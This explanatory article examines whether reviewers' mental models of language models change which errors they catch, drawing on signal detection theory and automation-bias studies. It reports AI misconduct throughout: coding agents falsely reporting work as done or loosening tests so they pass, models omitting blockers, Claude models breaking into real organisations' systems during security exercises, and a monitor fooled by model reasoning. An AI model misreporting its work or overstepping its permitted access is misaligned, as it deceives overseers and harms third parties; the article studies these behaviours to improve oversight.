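# How Reviewers' Mental Models of Language Models Affect the Errors They Catch

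## What a reviewer's mental model is and how error catching is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text and computer code that people need to check. A reviewer, whom some researchers call an overseer, is anyone who checks, approves or rates that output. Examples include an editor reading a draft, a developer deciding whether to accept a change to a program, and a paid rater comparing two answers so that a company can train its next model. Reviewers start with some idea of what a language model is and how it tends to behave, which psychologists call a mental model. Research on whether this mental model changes which mistakes a reviewer catches is recent. Few experiments test the question directly, and their results are mixed.

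*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands by themselves. A developer asked an agent to update a pull request (a set of proposed changes to a shared program). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." The developer could accept the report or spend time checking it. The agent had pushed its work to the wrong branch, so the pull request had not changed. Because the tests really had passed, even a careful rereading of their results would not have revealed the error. The developer questioned the report only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

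Cases like this are common. Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). A claim counted as unsupported if it merely went further than the agent's own records, so 37% is not a failure rate for the work itself. Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 disputed claims by type, and 69% overstated how much the agent had achieved. I would rely less on this second figure because it comes from conversations in which a user challenged the agent and the agent backed down, so it covers only errors that somebody noticed.

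 What users notice is exactly what a mental model might affect.

### Mental models, functional and structural

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, describe mental models as internal representations that people build from experience and use to understand, explain and predict what happens around them. A mental model can be crude and still be useful. One of their examples is the idea that a computer displays whatever someone types and "remembers" it somewhere inside the casing, which is enough for writing a letter.

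A functional mental model covers how to use a system, and a structural one also covers how the system works inside. A structural model should help most when something breaks, because a person who knows only how to use the system has no concepts for working out what went wrong. In one study of a program that picked songs for personal radio stations, all participants learned that the program looked for similar artists, and half also learned how it computed similarity. The researchers tested participants' mental models with six multiple-choice questions and weighted each answer by how many of the four options the person felt able to rule out. Confident wrong answers therefore lowered a person's score more than hesitant ones. This weighting seems right for reviewing too, because a firm false belief about a system can do more damage than a vague one.

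In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to an AI writing assistant. One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other group's video also explained how it works. The researchers then planted spelling and grammar mistakes in the assistant's suggestions. They expected structural knowledge to matter because it does with older machines. For example, drivers who understand how adaptive cruise control works are better at overriding unsafe behavior.

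It is hard to form a good mental model of a language model. *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* (Hoefer, 2025) lists three obstacles to what the design researcher Donald Norman calls a mental model's "predictive power". The same request can produce different outputs, conversation in ordinary language encourages people to treat the system as human, and companies replace the underlying model while the product looks the same. So people rely on what they already know. In Hoefer's test of a voice-controlled calendar, one participant who had used Zoom's transcription assumed they had to "speak like a computer", although the calendar generally handled long, rambling stories well. Kulesza and colleagues warn that such mental models can be surprisingly hard to change, even when people know of evidence against them.

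### Dennett's three stances

Experimenters who want people to think of a language model in a particular way often start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, which he called stances, that a person might use to predict a chess computer's next move.

The physical stance means predicting the machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice for anything with so many parts, so people mostly use it for breakdowns, such as predicting that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. The design stance means assuming that the machine will do what its designers built it to do, and predicting its behavior by following the program. The intentional stance means ascribing information and goals to the machine and asking what the most rational move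 would be. Dennett thought this was a player's best hope against the strongest chess computers of the day, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program.

He treated the choice of stance as practical and did not claim that the computer really has beliefs. One person can switch stances, taking the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to redesign it, and the physical stance to repair it.

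Design-stance and intentional-stance predictions both fail when the machine malfunctions, but intentional-stance predictions also fail when the design is poor, because they are based on the machine doing the sensible thing. In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14. No plausible goal explains that error, so a reviewer who asks only what the agent was trying to achieve has little reason to check the count.

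Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, turned Dennett's stances into videos of under five minutes. One presented language models as machines (the physical stance), one as tools (design) and one as companions (intentional). The videos match Dennett's stances only loosely. Explaining how a model generates text mostly means explaining its program, which he would have put under the design stance. His intentional stance requires only goals, information and rationality, and he says we need not suppose the system shares human inclinations or pleasures. A companion is much more than a rational system with goals, so if the companion video changes what people do, that is evidence about the effect of treating a model as something like a person, and much weaker evidence about the effect of treating it as something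 that pursues goals.

### How developers train a language model

People disagree about what a language model is partly because of how developers make it. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, after which it can plausibly continue almost any document. Next they collect preference ratings, in which people judge one answer to be better than another, and adjust the model toward the kind of answer people prefer. They often do this through a reward model, a second model that learns to imitate the ratings and so can inherit the raters' mistakes. Finally, they give the model tasks, such as programming jobs, and reinforce whatever behavior led to success, which they often measure with an automatic check such as a set of tests.

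The autocomplete view, that a language model is a machine for continuing text with likely words, focuses on the text prediction stage of training. The agent view, that a model pursues goals and chooses actions to reach them, focuses on the reinforcement stage. The person view, that one can understand and manage a model like a human colleague or companion, appeals largely because of the human ratings stage, which favors a helpful conversational manner. All three stages shape the same model, so a reviewer who holds any of these views can be right about part of its training.

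### Hits, false alarms and the trouble with counting errors

The number of errors caught is a poor measure of whether a mental model helps a reviewer, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point about memory tests. If a test shows people only faces they have seen before, someone with total amnesia who always answers "yes" gets a perfect score. An experiment that gives reviewers only wrong answers to check has the same flaw.

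Signal detection theory deals with it by counting two things. A hit is a wrong answer that the reviewer flags, and a false alarm is a right answer that the reviewer flags. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the reasoning. Each item gives the observer some inner amount of evidence, in our case a feeling that the answer is off. Wrong answers produce more of that feeling on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags an answer when the feeling passes some threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups lie, whatever the threshold:

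$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer flags, $F$ is the share of right answers that the reviewer flags, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A $d'$ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. The criterion is $c = -\frac{1}{2}[z(H)+z(F)]$, which is positive if the reviewer is reluctant to flag answers and negative if the reviewer flags them readily.

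Computer scientists more often report precision ($P$), the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall ($R$), which is the same as the hit rate. F1 combines them into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$.

Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| Right answers flagged (of 80) | 8 | 18 |
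| Hit rate (recall) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.81 | 1.79 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.38 | −0.14 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

B catches 21% more errors than A (three more), but their $d'$ values are the same to within rounding. B flags items more readily but is no better at telling correct items from incorrect ones, so A could catch as many errors by flagging more. Reporting only the 21% increase could therefore make it seem that B's training, or B's view of language models, had improved B's ability to detect errors.

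F1 falls from 0.67 for A to 0.62 for B, which makes B look worse. That is also misleading, because F1 depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. If 50 of the 100 answers were wrong and both reviewers kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, A's F1 would be 0.78 and B's would be 0.82. Equal sensitivity also doesn't make the two reviewers equally useful. In the original 100 answers, B misses three errors and A misses six, but B raises ten more false alarms. B is therefore the better reviewer when a missed error does more than about three and a third times as much harm as a false alarm, as it surely does in code that controls a medical device.

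Yang and colleagues built an automatic detector of unsupported claims that was more sensitive than a plain request to the same language model to find them. Recall rose from 60% to 87% and precision from 79% to 91%. Converted with the formula above, these figures give a $d'$ of about 2.0 for the plain request and 3.1 for the detector. A change in suspicion alone cannot produce both more hits and fewer false alarms.

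Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items later in a shift. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in their criterion, which can be corrected with remedies that would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same framework to people who oversee AI, and covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

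The formula for $d'$ assumes that the evidence follows normal curves with equal spread for wrong and right answers. Researchers can test that assumption if reviewers rate their confidence on a scale, but not if they only flag or pass each answer. Small samples are a more common problem. With 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones, the standard error on A's $d'$ is roughly 0.35, so a single reviewer's score could easily be off by half a point.

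### Detection, reliance, trust and preference

Many experiments on people and AI measure only something related to error catching, and it is easy to mistake their results for measurements of error catching itself.

Reliance means acting on a model's output, and researchers usually measure it as agreement with the model's answer. Agreement alone is a poor measure because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers can't infer reliance when the person and the AI already agreed. Someone who would have given the model's answer to 80 of 100 questions anyway can show 80% agreement without ever relying on the model. Researchers can measure reliance better by collecting the person's own answer first, then showing the model's advice and checking whether the person changes their answer.

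People can get good results from relying on an AI without catching its errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who must decide whether to take an AI's advice when the two disagree. (In that model a hit means accepting correct advice, so a "liberal" person is a trusting one, the opposite of a liberal flagger.) Suppose the person is right 60% of the time alone and the AI 90%, with independent errors and two possible answers to each question. A person who can't tell good advice from bad and accepts 90% of both ends up right 87% of the time. A more discerning person, who accepts 60% of the good advice and 20% of the bad, has a $d'$ of about 1.1 but ends up right only 80% of the time. An experiment that scored final accuracy would therefore rank the less discerning person higher.

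Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and argue that reported trust is no substitute for observing whether people rely on AI appropriately, meaning that they tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. A person who distrusts a system may still have to use it. Trust is useful to a reviewer when it is calibrated, so that it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. A questionnaire alone cannot establish this, because researchers also need to know how reliable the system was. Chen and colleagues separately measured beliefs about the model's mental capacities with a questionnaire, trust with a single seven-point question, and reliance on factual answers with a second experiment.

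Preference ratings measure detection even less directly. A rater comparing two answers has to pick one even if both contain errors or neither does, and may knowingly choose an answer with a small mistake because it is clearer. Researchers can score preferences as hits or false alarms only if they know independently which answers are correct. But preference ratings are the judgments used in training, so a mental model that changed preferences without affecting detection could still matter.

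### Three ways a mental model could matter

A mental model could change where a reviewer looks. Someone with the autocomplete view might check names, quotations and references, because plausible text can be false. Someone with the agent view might check whether the agent took a shortcut to make the tests pass. Either view could help reviewers catch some errors and make them miss others, and an average over all errors would hide both effects. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, shows the benefit of looking in the right place. It compared the builders' final reports with the record of what they did. In all nine unsupported reports, the builder claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run. A reviewer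 with limited time should focus on claims of success, and in particular on whether the delivered version is the one that was tested.

A reviewer's mental model could also change how suspicious they must be before flagging something. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. A warning that language models make things up might work the same way, turning a reviewer A into a reviewer B and raising both hits and false alarms.

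A reviewer's mental model could also change how much effort the reviewer feels responsible for. A developer who thinks of the agent as a capable colleague may assume it has already checked the work, while one who thinks of it as a text predictor may feel that nobody has. This is a guess about motives, though it resembles automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself.

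Effort is hard to measure because a change in effort can look like a change in sensitivity or criterion. Suppose reviewer A examines a random half of the answers as carefully as before and accepts the rest without reading them. Hits fall to 7 of 20 and false alarms to 4 of 80. By the formulas, $d'$ drops from 1.8 to about 1.3 and the criterion rises from 0.4 to 1.0, as if A had become both less perceptive and more trusting. But A's judgment of the answers they read hasn't changed. To see that, an experimenter would need a record of which answers A opened and for how long, along with the list of flags.

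## Autocomplete, agent or person: the case for each view

Researchers have made a serious case for each of the three views, and a reviewer would spend time on different checks depending on which view they held. The researchers are arguing about what language models are and rarely discuss reviewing, so we mostly have to infer how each view affects the errors a reviewer will catch.

### The autocomplete view

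*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its best-known name. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". It argues that people automatically form a partial picture of any writer they read, even one they will never meet, including what the writer believes and wants to communicate. A language model learned from text alone and never shared a thought with a listener, so Bender and colleagues conclude that the picture people form when reading its output corresponds to nobody.

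Fluent text can mislead a reviewer because it seems to come from someone who knows the subject. Bender and colleagues warn that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, though they base the warning on how people understand language and did not measure the effect. One of their examples is a biography of a Russian mercenary leader by GPT-3, a 2020 model, which is full of years, units and campaigns and reads as if someone had looked them up.

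Shanahan (2022) makes the case more calmly in *Talking About Large Language Models*. A model given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Given a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, it will continue with "the Shire". The first answer is true of the world and the second only of a novel, but according to Shanahan, the model found likely next words in both cases. He distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing where Burundi is.

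Companies don't sell raw text predictors, which is an obvious objection to the autocomplete view. Shanahan replies that training on human ratings changes the question only a little, so that the model now supplies likely words "that users and raters would most approve of". This amendment makes the view more useful to reviewers, who can expect wrong answers to lean toward what people like to hear when the truth is unwelcome.

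McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, turned the autocomplete view into predictions that could have failed. They borrowed their method from cognitive science, where researchers often explain an intelligent system by the problems it developed to solve. Clark's nutcracker, for example, stores thousands of seeds a year and must find them again, which explains why it does better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored seeds. Language models were trained to predict the next word of internet text. If that training still affects how they handle other tasks, they should be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks such as decoding a cipher, where likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

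The experiments supported this. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. It reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was probable and 53% when it was improbable. It also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

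GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these percentages don't show how often current models fail. But Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, report that McCoy and colleagues later found similar effects in OpenAI's o1, an early example of a model that reasons at length before answering, though o1 is also old now.

For a reviewer, the form of the wrong answers matters more than their number. In one cipher test, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," a fluent English sentence that doesn't look like a decoding error. When the right answer is odd, the wrong one may read better, so a reviewer's sense that something is off could mislead them. Rereading the answer won't help, so the reviewer has to go back to the input and work out at least part of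 the answer again.

Someone with the autocomplete view should therefore distrust details that come in a standard form, such as references and figures. They should check hardest where a task looks like a common one but differs in some detail, such as a standard contract with one unusual clause or a tax rule with a local exception. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the right answer mattered more than the probability of the input, which suggests that a reviewer should worry more about whether the correct result would look strange than about whether the request was strange.

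The same reviewer will have trouble noticing errors that are related to each other. Someone who sees a model's output as only a string of likely words has little reason to connect a weakened test in one file with a positive summary written twenty minutes later. The view may also cause false alarms, because a person who regards every sentence as a guess will doubt the correct ones too.

The autocomplete view fits chatbots better than agents by Shanahan's own standard. He objects to saying that a model by itself "believes" something, because it has no access to anything its words could be checked against. He allows that such talk is more reasonable for a larger system that does have access. A coding agent that runs a program and reads the error message has such access, at least in a small way. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) also defines a language model as a program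 for continuing text, but describes current models as "surely more than" stochastic parrots.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) objects to the word "just" in claims that a model is just predicting the next word. He draws on the vision scientist David Marr, who held that we can describe the same information-processing system by its purpose, its procedure or the physical parts that carry out the procedure. These descriptions are compatible. Explaining how nerve cells in the skin compare their firing rates doesn't show that nobody feels cold, and fully explaining next-word prediction likewise doesn't settle whether it is also useful to describe a model as having goals.

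### The agent view

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that predicting the next word can involve modelling the person who wrote the text. People write with beliefs and aims, so the opening of a document reveals something about its author, and a system can predict the rest better if it infers what sort of author wrote it. Andreas claims that language models sometimes do partly represent an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation then shapes what they write.

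In a toy experiment that illustrates the idea, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three equal groups of authors. One group believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small language model on 10,000 short articles with no author labels. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state midway through an article. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first group, it wrote that group's statements 89% of the time.

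Andreas also describes an earlier experiment by Radford and colleagues on a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the model tracked whether the review was favorable, and setting that unit's value made the model write praise or complaints, depending on the value.

Andreas's toy model could act like an author with consistent beliefs, although it had none of its own from one article to the next. Andreas does not conclude that a language model is an agent, but the result suggests that reviewers should expect related errors to occur together. Andreas imagines a text that begins by giving evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else a person who believes that would believe. A reviewer who finds one false premise should suspect everything that depends on it, and should check whether the premise came from their own request.

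Training on tasks makes the case for the agent view stronger than it was when Andreas wrote in 2022, because this training reinforces any behavior that passes the developers' automatic check, even if it doesn't complete the task. A reviewer can therefore usefully ask what the easiest way to pass the check would have been, without deciding whether the model wants anything.

Recent model behavior fits this view. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than an earlier model to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

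Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious cases. Claude models working on security exercises were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them, and they broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic found "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and "biased reasoning", a habit of interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

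In the case that worried Anthropic most, researchers edited the evidence available to the model and reran it from points partway through the record. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This looks much more like pursuing a task than like a slip in wording. A determined defender of the autocomplete view could still reply that, after hours of attacking, the most likely continuation is more attacking.

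A reviewer with the agent view will look for shortcuts, actions outside the scope of the request, and obstacles that the final report leaves out. They will be slower to find errors that serve no purpose, such as the agent's reporting 14 after adding four to-do files to six, or GPT-4's bringing up the apocalypse.

The agent view can also lead a reviewer to find motives that aren't there. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Ibrahim and Cheng worry that the word "deception" suggests the model intended to deceive, and that it encourages people to treat behavior in one setting as a lasting trait. A reviewer who decides that an agent is a liar may search its next job for lies when the actual problem is a badly written instruction.

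### The person view

The everyday argument for the person view is that it helps people predict what a model will say. To guess how ChatGPT will answer a request, they can imagine how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant would answer. Shevlin takes this success seriously. He compares the output of models trained only to predict text to exquisite corpse, the Surrealists' game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. Models that developers have trained to keep a character are much steadier. They keep one manner and one apparent purpose, take in new information and cooperate with other agents, and Shevlin finds this hard to explain without crediting them with something like beliefs and desires.

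Shevlin thinks people may reasonably attribute beliefs and desires to a model, because they attribute these largely based on behavior. He sees little reason to expect nausea or pain in a model, because these depend on particular bodily machinery. He stops well short of treating a model as a colleague or companion, so his position is closer to the agent view than to that of a user who thinks of a chatbot as a friend.

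A reviewer who sees the model as a person expects the faults of an eager junior employee, who agrees too readily, guesses at an ambiguous instruction instead of asking, and says the work is finished when it isn't. These expectations are useful because most of the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues collected overstated what the agent had achieved, a fault that most people who have managed a junior employee would expect.

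The person view first misleads reviewers about a model's skills. A person who can decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places can also decode one that shifts them by 12, but GPT-4 did far better with a shift of 13, which is over a hundred times more common in internet text. After seeing a hard task done well, a reviewer could reasonably skip checking a human colleague's work on a related easy one. Doing so is riskier with current models, because their skills are uneven too.

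Reviewers can also make mistakes by believing a model's statements about itself. A colleague who says "I ran the tests" remembers running them and would be embarrassed if the claim turned out to be false. Shevlin gives the example of Claudius, an instance of Claude that ran a vending-machine business in Anthropic's offices. It claimed to have visited an address in person and planned to make deliveries in "a blue blazer and a red tie". He points out that models learned from human writing, which constantly refers to inner states, so they would talk about their own thoughts and feelings whether or not they had any.

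Experts can be misled by a model's account of itself when the account is plausible. In July 2026, Anthropic explained that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, as the models' written reasoning had regularly stated. By September, it regretted having made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". One kind of automatic monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the most serious incident because it also relied on the model's reasoning, from which it concluded that the setting was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

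As a compromise, some researchers recommend treating a model's conversation as role play. The reviewer asks what the character would do, without assuming that anybody is behind it. Shanahan (2024) notes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that this framing lets people describe models in human terms "with a degree of impunity". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar recommendation under the name "pretend play".

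Shevlin doubts that people can keep this up, because companies build companion chatbots to trigger the social reflexes that users would have to suppress. He also thinks the comparison is incomplete. A character on stage behaves predictably because an actor with real intentions is playing the part, so someone who denies that the model has intentions has to explain its predictability some other way.

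### The case that the view hardly matters

A skeptic can accept much of this and doubt that it makes any difference to the work of checking. Shanahan provides some support. People say that a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed, and no harm comes of it, because nobody goes on to reason with the watch. The way people talk about a machine may have little to do with how they check its work. (Shanahan himself worries that language models are convincing enough to blur the line.)

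The skeptic argues that reviewers catch errors because they have feedback, time and responsibility. The developer whose agent pushed its work to the wrong branch didn't need a theory of language models to notice the mistake, because the pull request still showed conflicts. A reviewer with two minutes for each change will miss a lot whatever they believe about the model, and one who has to answer the phone when the billing system fails will probably look harder.

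This position is strongest where feedback comes quickly. It is weaker for preference ratings, because raters who never learn which answer was right can't correct their mistaken expectations. Extra time doesn't resolve this either, because reviewers still have to choose where to spend it, and that choice may depend on what kind of error they expect.

### A false report that the tests pass

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the way a shop's billing program calculates refunds. The agent changes several files and reports that all the tests pass, but the refunds are still wrong. A missing file may have stopped the tests from running, and the agent wrote its usual closing sentence anyway. The agent may have loosened a test that kept failing. Or the tests may have passed on a working copy that differs from the version the agent delivered. The table shows what each reviewer would probably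 do and whether that would expose the problem.

| Reviewer | Likely check | Tests never ran | Agent loosened a test | Tests passed on a different copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete view | Ignores the sentence and reruns the tests on the delivered version | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Agent view | Looks for a shortcut in the test log and the test files | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
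| Person view | Asks the agent whether it ran the tests and had any trouble | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer | Probably misses it |
| Any view, with a fixed procedure | Runs the original tests on the delivered version | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |

These entries come from reasoning, not data, and a real reviewer might well do more than one of these things. But they show how an experiment could go wrong. If the three problems were equally common, reviewers with the autocomplete view and reviewers with the agent view would each catch two thirds of them. A researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that the view makes no difference, even though the two groups missed different errors.

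Asking the agent can be useful. The disputed claims that Yang and colleagues sorted all involved an agent backing down after a user challenged it, so they can't show how often agents stick to a false claim or give up a true one under pressure. A reviewer would need both figures to know how much to trust an answer. In the case of the different copy, the agent could truthfully say that it ran the tests and they passed.

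The last row is the skeptic's best argument, because a developer who follows that procedure will catch all three problems without having any opinion about language models. But whoever wrote the procedure probably wouldn't have specified the original tests unless they suspected that an agent might change them. So mental models may matter more for the people who design checks than for those who carry them out.

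### How common the views are, and how they relate to trust

Most people don't hold any of these views in pure form. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain why. They gathered about 11,800 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) and an assistant (8%). In total, about 17% of answers compared AI to an assistant, child, teacher or friend, which fits the person view.

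None of the 20 groups corresponds to autocomplete, although one participant wrote "Its a computer predicting the next word". The search engine and library groups, at 14% together, may matter more for reviewing than autocomplete or friend. Someone who believes the system looks answers up will expect outdated or badly chosen sources, but has little reason to expect a source that doesn't exist.

Over the period, the share of people's metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%. The average warmth of the metaphors rose by 41%, while their average competence fell by 8%. In one survey Shevlin cites, about two thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a greater than zero chance of having conscious experiences. In another of these surveys, which covered some seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious.

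Researchers also often describe models in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng used a program that estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about a system better than "it" would. Among computer science abstracts that mention large language models, the share with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. This measures only wording, and a researcher who writes that a model "knows" something may still hold the autocomplete view. But Ibrahim and Cheng argue that the words influence how people think. For example, researchers who call a model's excessive agreement "sycophancy" may try to fix it with prompts about independence and self-assertion, as if it were a character flaw. Ibrahim and Cheng don't want to abolish such language, which they say has also led to useful methods.

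Metaphors are only weakly related to trust. Cheng and colleagues first predicted each person's trust in AI from demographics, the date and how much the person used AI tools, which together explained 12% of the variation. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%. Scores for each metaphor's human-likeness, warmth and competence explained a further 6%, for a total of 21%. Cheng and colleagues describe metaphors and perceptions as strong predictors of trust, but demographics, date and use account for more than half of the explained variation.

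The 3% could underestimate how much mental models matter. One sentence is a crude record of what somebody thinks. If people who think of AI as a helpful assistant use it more, the analysis attributes part of the metaphor's effect to how much they use it. The warmth and competence scores are also rough, because they come from a program that compares the wording with lists of warm and cold words. It rated "It grinds my gears" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold.

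The 3% could also be too high, because trust may shape the metaphor rather than the reverse. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't establish causes. They also didn't ask anyone to find an error, so the study gives the skeptic some support about trust but no direct evidence about error detection.

### What the evidence has to decide

The most direct test is to describe the same model to different reviewers as a text predictor, an agent or a colleague, and count hits and false alarms for each type of error. If neither count changes, the skeptic is right, at least about labels. If both rise, the label has probably made reviewers more suspicious but no better at telling errors from correct work. To support a particular view, reviewers given its label would have to get better at finding the errors it predicts, perhaps while getting worse at finding others.

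A label such as "autocomplete" gives a reviewer much less than real knowledge of how a language model works. Shanahan advises people to keep reminding themselves how these models actually work, which assumes that knowing the mechanism improves judgment. It might, but a reviewer could also correctly believe that the model produces likely words and still have no idea which sentence on the page is wrong.

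A reviewer who consistently acts on a view will still gain nothing if the errors are not where that view leads them to look. Reviewers who hold the autocomplete view should expect errors to cluster where the right answer is improbable. Those who hold the agent view should expect them where a shortcut would pass the check, and those who hold the person view should expect them where a human assistant would also make mistakes. Researchers can compare these expectations with the mistakes that current models make, and can test whether reviewers' expectations become more accurate with experience.

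Preference ratings need a separate test. A rater who sees the model as a companion might notice a mistake but forgive it because the answer was kind, while one who sees it as autocomplete might mark down a correct answer for sounding too human.

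## What research on automation found about trusting machines and people

Psychologists ran versions of this test long before chatbots existed. They gave people advice, said it came from a machine or a person, and recorded what people did when the advice was wrong. Others studied how well people monitor a machine that usually works. Most of this research appeared between 1983 and 2019 and involved cockpits, control rooms and simple estimates, so it can only suggest how people will review fluent text. But the experimenters often planted the errors themselves, so they could count how many of them people missed.

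### Watching a machine that usually works

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described why it is hard for people to supervise automated systems. A company automates a job because a machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to make sure the machine is doing it properly. That person has to watch a display on which almost nothing happens, which even motivated people can't do well for more than about half an hour. They also get less practice at the job, so they are worse at taking over when something breaks. And if a computer makes the decisions because human judgment isn't good enough, the person supervising it has no good way to tell which decisions to reject. Someone reviewing a program they couldn't have written has much the same problem.

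Later researchers distinguished complacency from automation bias. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little and so missing its faults. Automation bias means following a machine instead of checking, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to a problem because the machine didn't point it out, as when a lawyer accepts a summary that leaves out a contract's most important clause. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite better information that contradicts it, as when a lawyer accepts a summary containing an invented clause. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias erodes people's ability to control AI systems, even when a person formally approves each decision.

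*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment, which compared people's errors on a simulated flight task with and without a computerized aid. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes the design and results in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges went into the red. Half also had the aid, which announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

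The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. A glance at the gauges or the map would have exposed all 12 failures.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
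| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about two thirds of its six wrong instructions. Only one participant followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Over the whole session, the group with the aid did better than the group without it. The published abstract reports the opposite, which is true only of the six unannounced events. People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about one event in five, assuming people kept using it in the same way.

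Underestimating a machine's reliability evidently doesn't guarantee that people will check it. The aid announced 94% of events, but on average the participants thought it had announced only 81%. They also underestimated how often its instructions were right, by about as much. Yet they still followed the aid when it was wrong, even though they knew that the gauges beside it were perfect.

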